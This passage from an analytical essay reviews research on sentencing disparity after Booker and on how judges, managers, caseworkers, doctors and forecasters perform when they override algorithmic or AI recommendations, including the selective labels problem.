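Disparity in sentence length doubled, from 2.6 to 5.3 months. But half of that rise came before *Booker*, in the PROTECT Act period, when Congress had just tightened the rules. In cases without a mandatory minimum, the whole rise came before *Booker*, and Yang found no significant change between the PROTECT Act period and the last period. Greater discretion therefore cannot be the only cause. The estimates are also imprecise. For all cases, the 95 percent confidence interval was 3.1 to 5.1 months in the PROTECT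 Act period and 4.5 to 6.2 months in the last period.

The departure figures fit the legal changes much better. Differences between judges in how often they went below the range shrank under strict review and more than doubled afterwards. Yang found that Democratic appointees and women were more likely to go below the range, and that judges appointed after *Booker* seemed less attached to the guidelines than colleagues who had served when the guidelines were binding.

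The U.S. Sentencing Commission (2019) later compared judges within 30 cities, using cases from fiscal years 2005 to 2017. Law360 reported that differences between judges grew in most of the cities, and that the Commission concluded sentence length there increasingly depends on which judge gets the case. Since *Booker* came early in fiscal 2005, the study includes almost no cases from before the decision. It is evidence that differences between judges grew under advisory guidelines, but not that they had been smaller under binding ones.

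Oklahoma City was an exception. Its average sentence went from a little over 7 percent below the guidelines in 2007–11 to more than 19 percent below in 2011–17, yet disparity between its judges shrank. Judges with more freedom can stay consistent if they agree about what is wrong with the rule. In the earlier model, they would all be correcting for the same shared error.

These studies compare advisory guidelines with binding ones. An organisation that has no recommendations faces a different choice, whether to introduce them, and the states provide better evidence on that. *The Effects of Voluntary and Presumptive Sentencing Guidelines*, a Texas Law Review article, finds that introducing state guidelines, including voluntary ones, can contribute to significant reductions in interjudge and racial disparity. A recommendation may therefore make decisions more consistent even if overseers are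 free to reject it.

### Racial disparity

Wide disagreement among judges and racial disparity can each exist without the other. Racial disparity is also harder to measure. Because clerks assign judges to defendants at random, researchers can compare judges directly. To compare racial groups, they have to adjust for other differences between the groups, and the result depends on which differences they choose.

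The Sentencing Commission's estimates caused the most alarm. The Commission found that, among men with similar cases, Black defendants' sentences were 5.5 percent longer than white defendants' before *Booker*, and 19.5 percent longer after *Booker* and the later decisions. Judge William Pryor, then the Commission's acting chair, cited growing disparities when he called for a new mandatory system. Federal defenders, whose clients would face that system, replied in *USSC Report on Racial Disparity Is Flawed and Being Misused* (2018) that the gap between Black and white defendants had fallen significantly since *Booker*. Both claims could be true if the defenders meant the plain difference in average sentences, which also depends on the mix of crimes and their penalties.

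Several academic studies contradict the U.S. Sentencing Commission. The Washington Sentencing Guidelines Commission's *Judicial Discretion Lit Review* quotes the main ones. Jeffery Ulmer, Michael Light and John Kramer found that racial differences in sentence length were slightly but significantly smaller after *Booker* than before the PROTECT Act. They also responded directly to the U.S. Sentencing Commission in *Racial disparity in the wake of the Booker/Fanfan decision* (2011). Yang cites that paper as finding no significant change in racial disparity, at least in sentence length.

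Joshua Fischman and Max Schanzenbach found in 2012 that racial disparity fell or hardly changed when the guidelines became less binding. Disparity did rise after the latest Supreme Court decisions, but they traced the increase mainly to mandatory minimums, which judges still had to obey. Suppose two men have a guideline range of 108 to 135 months, and the prosecutor charges only one of them with a crime that carries a ten-year minimum. Under binding guidelines, their lowest possible sentences are 120 and 108 months. If the range becomes advisory and the judge thinks 80 months is right for both, they get 120 and 80. The gap grows from 12 months to 40, although the judge wanted to treat them alike. If Black defendants face such charges more often, the racial gap grows too.

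Sonja Starr and Marit Rehavi started earlier in the process, with people arrested for similar conduct. They estimated that Black defendants received sentences about 10 percent longer, and that prosecutors' initial charging decisions could explain between half and all of this gap, especially decisions to charge crimes that carry a mandatory minimum. By the end of 2009 the gap was, if anything, slightly smaller than just before *Booker*.

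Starr makes the same case in *Did Booker Increase Disparity?*, a short 2013 article that the Federal Sentencing Reporter reprinted in 2024 (Starr, 2024). The article argues that the Commission's conclusions lack support and that limits on judges have historically strengthened prosecutors. The passages that the Washington commission quotes mostly concern race. They seriously challenge the Commission's racial estimates but do little to undermine Yang's comparison of judges, which uses random assignment and addresses a different question.

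The Commission's researchers rejected these criticisms and had serious doubts about the alternative method. Starr and Rehavi (2013) answered that their evidence still showed no increase in racial disparity since *Booker*, let alone one that *Booker* had caused.

Yang's later paper, *Free at Last*, contradicts them. It finds that after *Booker*, Black defendants received two months more in prison than white defendants, an increase equal to 4 percent of the average sentence. The gap was larger among judges appointed after the decision. Even this estimate is far smaller than the 14-point rise the Commission reported.

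Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers hold constant. Take two bank robbers who both showed a gun, and suppose the prosecutor leaves the gun out of one man's case. His guideline range is then 33 to 41 months, while the other man's is 57 to 71. If the judge sentences both at the midpoint, they get 37 and 64 months. A study that compares only people with the same guideline range finds that the judge treated both men correctly. One that starts from the arrest finds a gap of 27 months for the same conduct. The Commission's approach resembles the first and is suited to studying judges, while Starr and Rehavi's covers more of what happens to a defendant. Police may also treat the two groups differently, and a study that starts at arrest will miss some of that.

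The results also depend on the baseline. The Commission found the smallest demographic differences in the PROTECT Act years, from 2003 to 2005, so almost any later period looks worse than they do. The same later sentences look slightly better in Ulmer, Light and Kramer's comparison with the years before the Act.

Researchers also differ in how they handle trends. Comparing several years before a decision with several years after it attributes every change in between to the decision, including changes in crime and charging. Starr and Rehavi looked instead for a sudden jump in the racial gap. Departures rose immediately after *Booker*, so they reasoned that the gap should have jumped too if judges used their new freedom in a biased way. This is a good test for an immediate effect but would miss a gradual one. If judges who never worked under binding guidelines behave differently, as Yang found,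 the effect would grow only as they replaced earlier judges.

The evidence doesn't support the claim that *Booker* quadrupled racial bias among judges. A smaller, gradual increase remains possible, and several of these studies suggest that mandatory minimums are a more important cause of the racial gap.

### How discretion moved to prosecutors

Prosecutors have always chosen the charges, but before binding guidelines, a judge who disagreed with the choice could usually make up for it in the sentence. The guidelines took away much of that power. If a charge or an agreed fact fixes the range and the judge has to stay inside it, whoever controls the charge or the fact largely controls the sentence. Staff who enter the data for an algorithm can have similar power over the outcome.

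Prosecutors can use this power when they choose charges. Anderson and colleagues note that one prosecutor might charge a defendant so that he faces a ten-year minimum, while another would charge the same man so that he gets five years. Prosecutors and defendants can also agree on facts as part of a plea. In a 1996 survey, chief probation officers in two thirds of the responding districts reported that guilty pleas often came with agreed guideline facts or calculations.

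Prosecutors also controlled the most common kind of departure from the "binding" range. A judge could reduce a sentence for substantial assistance only if the prosecutor asked. According to Anderson and colleagues, such reductions grew from less than 5 percent of guideline cases in 1989 to nearly 20 percent in the mid-1990s, while judges departed in another 10 to 12 percent because the case was unusual.

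Frank Bowman argued in 2005 that making a guideline system more complex tends to strengthen prosecutors and weaken judges. The two sides can bargain over each fact that changes the sentencing range, and the prosecutor usually knows more about those facts than the judge does.

*Booker* gave judges more discretion by making the guidelines advisory, but prosecutors responded by relying more on mandatory minimums, the one limit the decision left in place. Yang reports that prosecutors said they became far less willing to forgo a mandatory minimum when judges were sentencing far below the guidelines. Prosecutors also seemed to choose charges that carried a mandatory minimum according to which judge had the case, perhaps by filing new charges after learning the judge's name.

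This behaviour weakens the natural experiment. Random assignment makes the cases alike when judges receive them, but not necessarily by the time of sentencing. If prosecutors add a mandatory minimum because a lenient judge drew the case, the resulting sentence still appears in the statistics as the judge's.

In the last period of Yang's table, removing cases with a mandatory minimum reduces the judge effect from 5.3 to 3.3 months. Yang takes this as a sign that prosecutors cause a large part of the measured disparity. But the removed cases tend to carry longer sentences, so the same percentage difference between judges amounts to more months, and the two-month drop probably overstates the prosecutors' part.

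### Consistency under an unfair rule

As the earlier model showed, judges who all follow a mistaken rule will agree with each other. Anderson and colleagues define disparity as the variation that would result if every possible decision-maker handled the same offender. By that definition, the old gap between crack and powder cocaine sentences did not count as disparity, because the rule produced it whoever the judge was.

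That rule greatly affected racial equality. Hofer and colleagues report that the gap between average sentences for Black and white defendants grew after the guidelines took effect, and cite research that traces this largely to the growing share of Black defendants sentenced for drug trafficking, especially in crack. The Commission's study found no sufficient policy reason for the 100-to-1 ratio, and in 1995 it proposed treating crack and powder cocaine equally, but Congress refused. A study that compares only people convicted of the same crime does not measure this effect.

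The size of such an effect depends on how often each group faces the rule:

group gap = (one group's share of the affected crime − the other's share) × excess sentence

If a rule added 40 unjustified months to the sentence for one crime, and that crime made up 30 percent of one group's cases and 10 percent of another's, the rule would create an 8-month gap between the groups' average sentences. This would happen even if every judge applied the rule perfectly and without prejudice.

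If judges can now depart from the guideline, and half of them remove the extra 40 months while the other half follow it, the gap between the groups halves, to 4 months. But two people who commit the same crime can now get sentences 40 months apart, depending on the judge. The same decisions have reduced racial disparity and increased disparity between judges. Anyone who looked only at the differences between judges would think discretion had made sentencing less fair.

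Rules can also treat different people too much alike. In a comment to the Commission, *Public Comment FPD Proposed Priorities* (2013), federal defenders object to the "unwarranted uniformity" that arises when one or two facts decide a punishment and other relevant differences are ignored. A courier and the organiser who hired him can face the same minimum sentence because they handled the same quantity of drugs.

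Letting individual judges correct a bad rule helps only the defendants who happen to get those judges. Changing the rule helps everyone it covers without widening the differences between judges, but the rule-maker has to recognise the mistake and have the power to fix it. When Congress rejected the Commission's crack proposal, judges still had to apply a rule that the people who had studied it thought was wrong.

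## Whether people improve on algorithms when they override them

Sentencing data can show whether judges agree with each other, but not whether their departures were right. A risk score predicts events that can be checked later, so it should be possible to count how often the people who overrode it were right. But overriding the score often prevents anyone from observing the outcome that would show who was right.

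### The selective labels problem

In the hypothetical bail hearing, the tool recommended release and the judge wanted to detain. If the judge detains the young man, nobody will learn whether he would have missed a court date or burgled another house. This is the selective labels problem. Outcomes, which machine-learning researchers call labels, exist only for the people a decision-maker released or approved. Similarly, a bank never learns how the applicants it rejected would have repaid their loans.

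Suppose a tool recommends release for 100 people. The judge detains 12 of them and releases 88, and 12 of those 88 miss court or commit a new offence, a failure rate of 13.6 percent. If none of the 12 detained people would have failed, following the tool would have produced a rate of 12 percent, and the judge detained 12 people unnecessarily. If all of them would have failed, the tool's rate would have been 24 percent, and every override prevented a failure. The court's records would be the same in both cases, so they can't show whether the overrides helped.

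A court can see what happens when a judge releases someone the tool would have detained, but not what a detained defendant would have done if released. A court that counts its visible mistakes will therefore find those of its lenient judges and miss those of its harsh ones. Researchers can't simply fill the gaps with the outcomes of released defendants who had the same score, since judges may have released them because they looked safer in ways the score doesn't capture.

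### Comparing bail judges with their algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) works around this problem in a study of 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city, using 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020. The city's tool gave each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention only for people with the highest new-arrest score, about 16 percent of cases. Judges could override it for any reason, and did so in 18 percent of cases. They detained 12 percent of the people it recommended releasing and released 54 percent of those it recommended detaining.

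Bail decisions suit this kind of study because the judges have one legal aim. They may consider a fact only if it bears on the risk of misconduct, meaning that the defendant misses court or is arrested again. They also tended to decide from a written report before a hearing of less than five minutes, so the researchers could read most of what the judges had read.

Which judge hears a case depends on who is on shift, so the choice of judge is close to random among people arrested at the same time and place. If one judge released everybody, the misconduct rate among that judge's defendants would be a good estimate of the rate for all defendants, including those whom other judges detained. No judge did this, but release rates ranged from just over 70 percent to more than 95 percent. Angelova and colleagues plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge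 released, drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100 percent. This gave an estimated misconduct rate of 14.7 percent for all defendants.

They then repeated the exercise using only defendants with low scores. For the 84.5 percent of defendants whom the tool recommended releasing, the estimate was 13.8 percent. Doing this at many cut-offs showed how the tool would have performed at any release rate of just under 70 percent or higher.

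Finally, they compared each judge with the tool at that judge's own release rate:

effect of a judge's discretion = misconduct rate among the people the judge released − misconduct rate if the tool had released the same share of people, lowest scores first

Holding the release rate fixed separates skill from strictness. A judge who agrees with the tool about who is riskier but wants to detain more people will override it often and still get a result of zero. Only a judge who ranks defendants differently can do better or worse than the tool. The researchers also corrected for luck, because some judges had at most a few hundred cases.

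On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. About 90 percent of judges did worse than the tool, and the other 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. The abstract of the 2025 published version repeats the 90 and 10 percent figures, but Angelova and colleagues describe the share who did no better than chance only as "most".

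The comparison with chance makes more sense beside the actual rates, though it sounds absurd for judges who followed the tool four times out of five.

| Who chooses the people to release | Share released | Misconduct among those released |
|---|---|---|
| The judges | 83% | 15.9% |
| The tool | 84.5% | 13.8% |
| Chance | Any | 14.7% |

When a court releases more than four fifths of defendants, even a useful tool can do little better than chance, and this one did only about one point better. A fairly small number of bad overrides can cancel that advantage. The table also implies that the people the judges detained were, on average, safer than the people they released. Releasing everyone would therefore have lowered the misconduct rate among released defendants, but total misconduct would have risen from about 13 to 15 cases per 100 defendants because more people would have been free to commit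 it.

The estimate that 90 percent of judges did worse than the tool is more reliable than the estimate that 70 percent did worse than chance. The first has a standard error of 6 points and the second 14, so the true share who did worse than chance could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 percent to nearly all. Both estimates depend on extending a line beyond the data. When Angelova and colleagues extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and made the assumptions most favorable to the judges beyond that point, at least 87 percent still did worse than the tool. Without the near-random assignment of judges, the same records would have been consistent with anywhere from 0 to 98 percent doing worse than the tool, depending on what one assumed about the detained defendants.

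Judges might also have cared more about violence than about missed court dates, which would make their overrides look worse than they were. But the results were similar when the researchers counted only violent arrests, and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. 95 percent of the judges did worse than a more sophisticated machine-learning model.

### What set the best judges apart

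Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into those who probably did worse than the tool and those with a reasonable chance of doing better. The weaker group raised misconduct by 3.5 points on average, and the stronger group lowered it by 1.5 points. A judge's performance in the first half of the period predicted performance in the second half fairly well, so the difference was not just luck.

The stronger judges overrode the tool about as often as the others, at the same risk scores, and gave similar weight to the facts the tool already used. Experience, sex, race, political affiliation, having a law degree and having been a prosecutor did not significantly predict which judges were stronger. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group, but that was the only significant result among the eight traits tested. With eight tests, there is roughly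 a one in three chance of at least one such result even if no trait matters.

The groups differed in how they used information that the tool left out. The weaker judges were much less likely to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct very well. They were also more willing to release people whose reports listed aggravating factors, such as a threat to the community, although these factors did predict misconduct. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the stronger ones put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, and less on race.

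The weaker judges also seemed to react to events that had nothing to do with the defendant. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while free awaiting trial, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by about 6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The stronger judges' rate hardly changed. This kind of variation, called occasion noise, would make anyone's overrides worse.

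Some of the stronger judges' success may have come from the release conditions they set rather than from better predictions. They were 13 percentage points more likely to order supervision and 9 points more likely to impose drug and alcohol conditions, which may themselves have prevented misconduct. The weaker judges relied more on money bail, which makes release depend partly on the defendant's savings. A judge who sets the same bail for a safe poor man and a dangerous rich one may end up releasing only the dangerous one, even after correctly judging the risk of each.

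### Hiring managers who overrule a test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that hired for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. An online test marked each applicant green, yellow or red, and managers could hire whomever they liked. Hiring a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired counted as an exception. On average, managers made 22 percent of the exceptions that their pool of applicants allowed.

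The researchers judged the hires by how long they stayed. Turnover mattered a great deal to the firms because new workers received several weeks of paid training, and half of those whose jobs had ended had left within 99 days. Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation above average, the hires stayed for 6 to 7 percent less time. The researchers found no sign that these workers made up for it by getting more done per hour.

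The selective labels problem arises here too, since nobody knows how long a rejected applicant would have stayed. But managers sometimes hired a passed-over applicant in a later month, which gives a partial answer. Compared with the red applicants hired ahead of them, passed-over green applicants stayed about 14 percent longer and passed-over yellow applicants 12 percent longer. The gap between passed-over greens and the yellows hired ahead of them was only 4 percent, and too uncertain to mean much.

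The main weakness is that the data show who started work but not who received an offer, so a manager whose green applicants all took better jobs would look like one who had overruled the test. The result also held among pools with at least as many green applicants as hires, where this is less likely to have happened. Because the comparison is between managers rather than individual choices, some exceptions could still have been good decisions.

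In this study, people who overrode more often tended to make worse decisions, while among the bail judges the frequency of overrides was unrelated to skill. So an employer can't assume that the person who overrides most often has the worst judgment about when to do it.

### When the overseer wants something else

An override can look like a bad prediction because the overseer had a goal other than prediction. Virginia added a risk tool to its sentencing guidelines in the early 2000s to divert low-risk nonviolent offenders from prison and jail. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* that judges changed their sentences in response to the tool but systematically departed from its recommendations. Neither public safety nor incarceration rates detectably improved.

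Stevenson and Doleac give more detail in the 2019 version of the study, though some of its estimates may have changed since. The judges diverted fewer than half of the offenders whom the tool recommended for diversion. Virginia's judges follow the main guidelines more than three quarters of the time, so they seem to have treated this recommendation differently. It still influenced their decisions, since offenders who just qualified for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail than those who just failed to qualify.

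Age explains much of this. Young people reoffend more, so the tool gave them high scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence because they think young people are less to blame. Introducing the tool raised young offenders' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older offenders, and full compliance would have raised it by 15. The overrides that spared young offenders were often mistaken as predictions, but many of them may have been right as sentences, and data on reoffending can't settle whether they were.

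Stevenson and Doleac suspect that the same reluctance to lock up young people affects bail decisions, where the law does not allow it as a separate aim. If so, studies of bail would overstate how badly judges predict. Angelova and colleagues checked this by comparing judges with the tool separately by defendants' age, race, education and seriousness of the charge. In every group, at least 74 percent of judges did worse than the tool, so leniency toward young defendants can't explain most of their result.

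Judges in Virginia did not always use their discretion in favour of disadvantaged defendants. In the courts where the tool had most influence, racial disparities grew after its introduction, partly because judges were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores.

### Child-welfare workers and a faulty score

An accident in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers test whether people notice when a recommendation is wrong. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which calls to investigate. Since August 2016 they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20, based on official records about the family. If the tool puts any child's risk of removal from home at 18 or more, the default is to investigate, and workers need a supervisor's approval to close the case.

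The county later discovered that database queries had been wrongly returning zeros, so the tool could treat a family with a long history as if it had none. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were wrong enough to change whether an investigation was the default. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores and compared them with what workers saw and did. Workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when departing from it required a supervisor's approval.

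The recalculated score avoids the selective labels problem because researchers can compute it for every call, including those that nobody investigated. But a worker who rejected a wrong score and did what the correct one would have recommended only matched a properly working tool, so the result doesn't show that workers can beat one. The workers had heard the call and could look up the same official records, so they had a good chance of spotting a missing history. Catching faulty inputs is useful in an office where software breaks, but it is a more modest skill than predicting better than a sound algorithm.

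De-Arteaga and colleagues also describe research on Maryland courts that resembles the test suggested earlier for Virginia's miscalculated worksheets. Human errors had made some sentencing recommendations too high or too low. Judges tended to discount the mistakenly high ones, but were more likely to follow mistakenly low ones for violent offences.

Studies of race in child welfare appear to conflict because they make different comparisons. According to *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues found that the Allegheny tool's decisions were racially biased and that workers reduced the bias by overriding erroneous ones. In a field experiment, *Better Together?* (2025) found that giving workers access to a risk score reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children. Cheng's team compared workers using a tool with the tool alone, while the experiment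 compared workers with and without a tool. These results can both be true if people and software have different biases and each corrects some of the other's. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared decisions before and after the Allegheny tool was introduced and found no significant change in disparities.

None of this shows that the workers' decisions were more accurate. Equal rates of investigation are a good sign if the children face equal risks, but workers could also equalise the rates by investigating the wrong families.

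### Parole officers in Georgia

The most favourable results for overrides come from parole supervision. In Georgia, a risk score from 1 to 10 determines whether a parolee is recommended for standard, high or specialised supervision, but the parole officer can choose a different level. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) examined 8,352 people whose scores put them next to a boundary between two levels. When officers chose stricter supervision than the tool recommended, the rearrest rate within three years was 5 to 8 percentage points lower (the overall rate was 61 percent). When officers chose lighter supervision, the rate did not change significantly.

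This doesn't show that the officers knew better than the tool, because a stricter override brings more supervision, which may reduce rearrests no matter who receives it. To credit the officers' judgment, a study would have to show that the people they picked benefited more from it than other parolees with the same scores would have.

The people they picked may also have differed from the others to begin with. The main analysis compares people who got an override with people who didn't, and officers didn't choose whom to override at random, even if officers themselves were assigned at random. People who got an override were slightly older and had fewer past arrests for drugs and property crime, though more convictions for violence. Assamidanov and Powell argue that officers choose riskier people for stricter supervision, which would make the true benefit larger than the estimate. But the estimate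 shrank from 8 to 5 points as they added controls for criminal history and the conditions and activities of supervision, which suggests that some of the apparent benefit came from existing differences between the two groups.

The lenient overrides are perhaps better evidence of good judgment. With all controls included, the results rule out an increase in rearrests of much more than one point, so officers may have found people who could manage with less supervision, though the same doubt about selection applies. Powell also works for the Georgia agency that employs the officers.

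### What the override rates count

The four studies with usable override rates each count something different.

| Overseers | What counts as an override | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Bail judges (Angelova and colleagues) | Detaining against advice to release, or the reverse | 18% of cases |
| Hiring managers (Hoffman and colleagues) | Hiring someone while a better-scoring applicant goes unhired | 22% of the possible exceptions |
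| Virginia judges (Stevenson and Doleac) | Not diverting an offender recommended for diversion | More than half of such recommendations |
| Georgia parole officers (Assamidanov and Powell) | Choosing a different level of supervision | 15% stricter and 11% lighter, among people near a boundary |

Within one system, the override rate can depend heavily on what the tool recommends. The bail judges overrode 18 percent of recommendations overall, but they rejected most recommendations to detain. A tool that recommended detention more often would probably have had a higher override rate, even with the same judges and equally good predictions.

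Official rates also exclude overrides made before a recommendation exists. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial work across the United States, mostly in Virginia, and visited eight jurisdictions. Virginia's pretrial officers, who prepare the risk scores for judges, can formally override a recommendation if they explain why in writing. Many admitted that they also influenced the score itself. One input is whether the defendant has a job of at least 20 hours a week, and one officer told Riley that he didn't care whether the work was on the books. Another officer might score the same man as unemployed. The judge would then receive a different recommendation, and if the judge followed it, the records would show no override.

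This shifts discretion in the same way that binding guidelines did when lawyers began to bargain over the facts. It also distorts studies of accuracy, because some of the tool's apparent performance comes from the people who fill in the form.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from their review that AI tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions so far. Judges often override the tools, and there is little evidence on when those overrides help.

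### Doctors, and contests between people and AI

Research on doctors is divided too. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Jason Abaluck and others on guidelines for treating atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The study found that measurable differences in how much patients stood to gain from treatment could not justify most departures from the guidelines. But Amy Finkelstein and colleagues found in 2022 that doctors and their close relatives were less likely than other patients to follow guidelines on medication. Doctors have good reason to choose well for their own families, so this may reflect expertise, though it doesn't show that their families ended up healthier.

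In a 2023 study by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues, showing radiologists an algorithm's predictions did not make their decisions more accurate on average unless they also had contextual information about the patient. That result reflects the overall effect of AI advice, so it includes errors from wrongly accepting the advice as well as from wrongly overriding it.

All of these studies involve guidelines or earlier software, and today's AI systems are much stronger. In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), Microsoft AI described a study it had published in *Science*. Its system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI made the right diagnosis 83 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for physicians with reference materials. On more typical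 emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 percent.

Comparing AI alone with doctors alone does not measure what happens when doctors override the AI, so it cannot show that they should never override such a system. In 100 of the emergency cases, the AI would get 20 wrong and the doctors would get 47 right. The published scores don't show whether those 47 include all, some or none of the 20 the AI got wrong. If doctors always insisted on their own diagnosis, accuracy would fall to 47 percent. If they overrode the AI only when it was wrong and they were right, accuracy would be between 80 and 100 percent, depending on how many of the AI's mistakes they got right.

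The value of overrides depends on a count that the contest doesn't make:

net gain = AI mistakes that the doctor corrects − correct AI answers that the doctor spoils

Suppose a doctor overrides the AI in 10 of the 100 cases. The AI was wrong in 6 of them, and the doctor finds the right diagnosis in 4 of those 6. The AI was right in the other 4 overridden cases, so the doctor has corrected 4 answers and spoiled 4. Accuracy stays at 80 percent, even though the AI was wrong in most of the cases the doctor overrode. Correcting the AI is harder in diagnosis than in a yes-or-no prediction, where rejecting a wrong answer automatically gives the right one.

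Simulated cases also leave out some of the information that would justify an override. A doctor at the bedside may notice that a patient is more confused than yesterday, or know that he never takes his pills. The AI's wide lead still matters, because it leaves doctors fewer wrong diagnoses to correct and more right ones that they could change by mistake. To find out whether doctors can correct the AI's mistakes, researchers would have to show them its diagnosis, let them change it and score both versions.

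### Hurricane forecasts

The experts who write the US National Hurricane Center's official storm forecasts can see what computer models predict. The centre has used AI models since June 2025 and ranks Google DeepMind's among its best tools, AFP reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026). An official forecast that differs from the DeepMind model's is therefore a kind of override, made by people who had the AI's advice.

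Hurricane forecasting also avoids the selective labels problem. A forecast doesn't change where the storm goes, so within days everyone learns how far off both the forecasters and the model were, whichever the public followed.

*The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Michael Lowry, September 2026) compared DeepMind's model with the official storm forecasts for the 2026 season up to September 6. The model predicted storms' paths more accurately, by up to 30 percent at five days ahead, and predicted their strength about as well. The forecasters would have predicted paths better on average if they had copied the model.

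However, the forecasters could not have known in advance which of the several models the centre consults would do best that season. A fairer test would compare the official forecasts with a rule fixed before the season, such as always following last year's best model or averaging the top few. The comparison also covers only part of one season, so a few unusual storms can change the averages. Forecasters may also have aims other than accuracy, such as avoiding a forecast that swings back and forth and confuses people who are deciding whether to evacuate.

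Even if the model remains more accurate than the forecasters, they may have useful information that it lacks. As in the earlier error model, moving the forecast only part of the way towards their own view could then be more accurate than either copying the model or ignoring it. The centre could check this by looking at which side of the model's track the storm passed each time the forecasters departed from it. If they usually moved the track in the right direction but too far, they should make smaller changes rather than stop making them.

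## Why people follow recommendations they should reject

Most of the bail judges in the last section would have done better by overriding less. Other overseers make the opposite mistake and accept wrong recommendations they are free to reject. Relying too heavily on a machine's output is usually called automation bias, but trust in the machine is only one possible cause. Overseers may also stay too close to the first number they see, or lack the time or facts to find the mistake. Some see the mistake but accept the recommendation because they fear being blamed if their override goes badly. These causes call for different remedies. For example, better training in spotting errors won't help a radiologist who already thinks the software is wrong but fears a lawsuit.

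### Trust, first numbers and missing facts

*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) tried to isolate the effect of trust in the machine. In the study, 292 people, mostly students in Zurich, predicted how American high-school students had ranked in a maths test, using nine facts about each student. Participants received a suggested answer from either a statistical model or another person. The two suggestions were never more than two percentiles apart, and participants knew that both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. Any difference in how they treated the suggestions was therefore probably due to their view of the source.

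Participants allowed to change the suggestion did so about as often when it came from the model as when it came from the person. When they changed it, they moved the model's number slightly less, by about 10.5 percentiles compared with about 11.4 for the person's.

People's changes to the suggestions made the predictions slightly worse. The average error was 18.0 percentiles for people who could adjust the suggestion and 17.4 for people who had to accept it. Those who could adjust it were also less likely to change suggestions that were at least 26 percentiles off (60 percent, compared with 64 percent of the more accurate ones), and they moved those suggestions by less (9.6 percentiles, compared with 11.3).

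These people changed 63 percent of all suggestions, so they were not approving everything automatically. They probably lacked the information they needed to spot large errors. They saw the same nine facts as the model, so a large error usually meant that a student had done surprisingly well or badly, and nothing on the screen would have revealed that. Overseers with case-specific information can do better, as the child-welfare workers in Allegheny County did when their tool's scores were wrong.

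Anchoring happens when a starting number shifts a later estimate toward it, and it can affect people who don't particularly trust the number's source. Participants in Sele and Chugunova's experiment found the suggestion already filled in, but none of them worked without seeing a number, so the experiment can't show how much it influenced them. Donohue describes a second kind of anchoring, which he considers more dangerous in sentencing. A risk score measures only how likely someone is to reoffend, so it may lead a judge to think mainly about confining the defendant to prevent further crimes, and less about what he deserves or whether he could reform. A judge could be anchored in this way even after rejecting the score's exact value.

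### Kentucky's bail recommendations

A recommendation can change decisions even if it gives the overseer no new information. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) tested this with a natural experiment in Kentucky. A court officer would phone a judge within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival in jail, describe the case and get a bail decision in a few minutes. A checklist gave each defendant up to 24 points for the risk of missing court or being rearrested. Scores of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. The officer could tell the judge the risk level, but not the points.

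In June 2011 a new state law added a recommendation to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money, which Albright calls lenient bail. High-risk defendants got no recommendation, and the checklist stayed the same. Judges could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk".

Albright studied about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013, leaving out offences for which the same law told police to stop making arrests. Lenient bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by 15 percentage points relative to the high-risk group, from a base of 31 percent, an increase of about half. The risk levels were already available, which suggests that the recommendation did more than inform judges about risk.

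However, the law also required officers to report the risk level, which had been optional, so some judges may have been hearing it for the first time. To separate the two changes, Albright compared defendants just below and just above the boundary between moderate and high risk. After the law, those just below the boundary were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail. Before the law, the gap was 6.5 points, because the "high" label made judges stricter and because people above the boundary more often had a felony conviction. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 points as the effect of the recommendation.

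Albright then used the boundary between low and moderate risk to estimate how often judges had used the levels before the law required it. Both sides of that boundary get the same recommendation, so a jump there should come from the label. The jump was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it, which suggests that judges had already used the levels in about 80 percent of cases. After correcting for the other 20 percent, the recommendation's own effect was between 4.6 and 6.2 points. That is a 30 to 40 percent rise in lenient decisions for marginal cases, since only 16 percent of defendants just above the high-risk boundary got lenient bail. The estimate is less certain than that range suggests, because Albright had less than three months of data from before the law.

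A simpler check gave a similar result. Judges hardly needed a risk level for people arrested for a misdemeanour who had no risk points, yet the rate of lenient bail for this group also rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 percent.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation lowered the cost of a mistake to the judge. The selective labels problem means that the public can see a mistaken release but not a needless detention. In Albright's model, the judge compares two expected costs:

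cost of lenient bail = chance of misconduct × blame for misconduct

cost of money bail = chance of detention × cost to the judge of detaining someone

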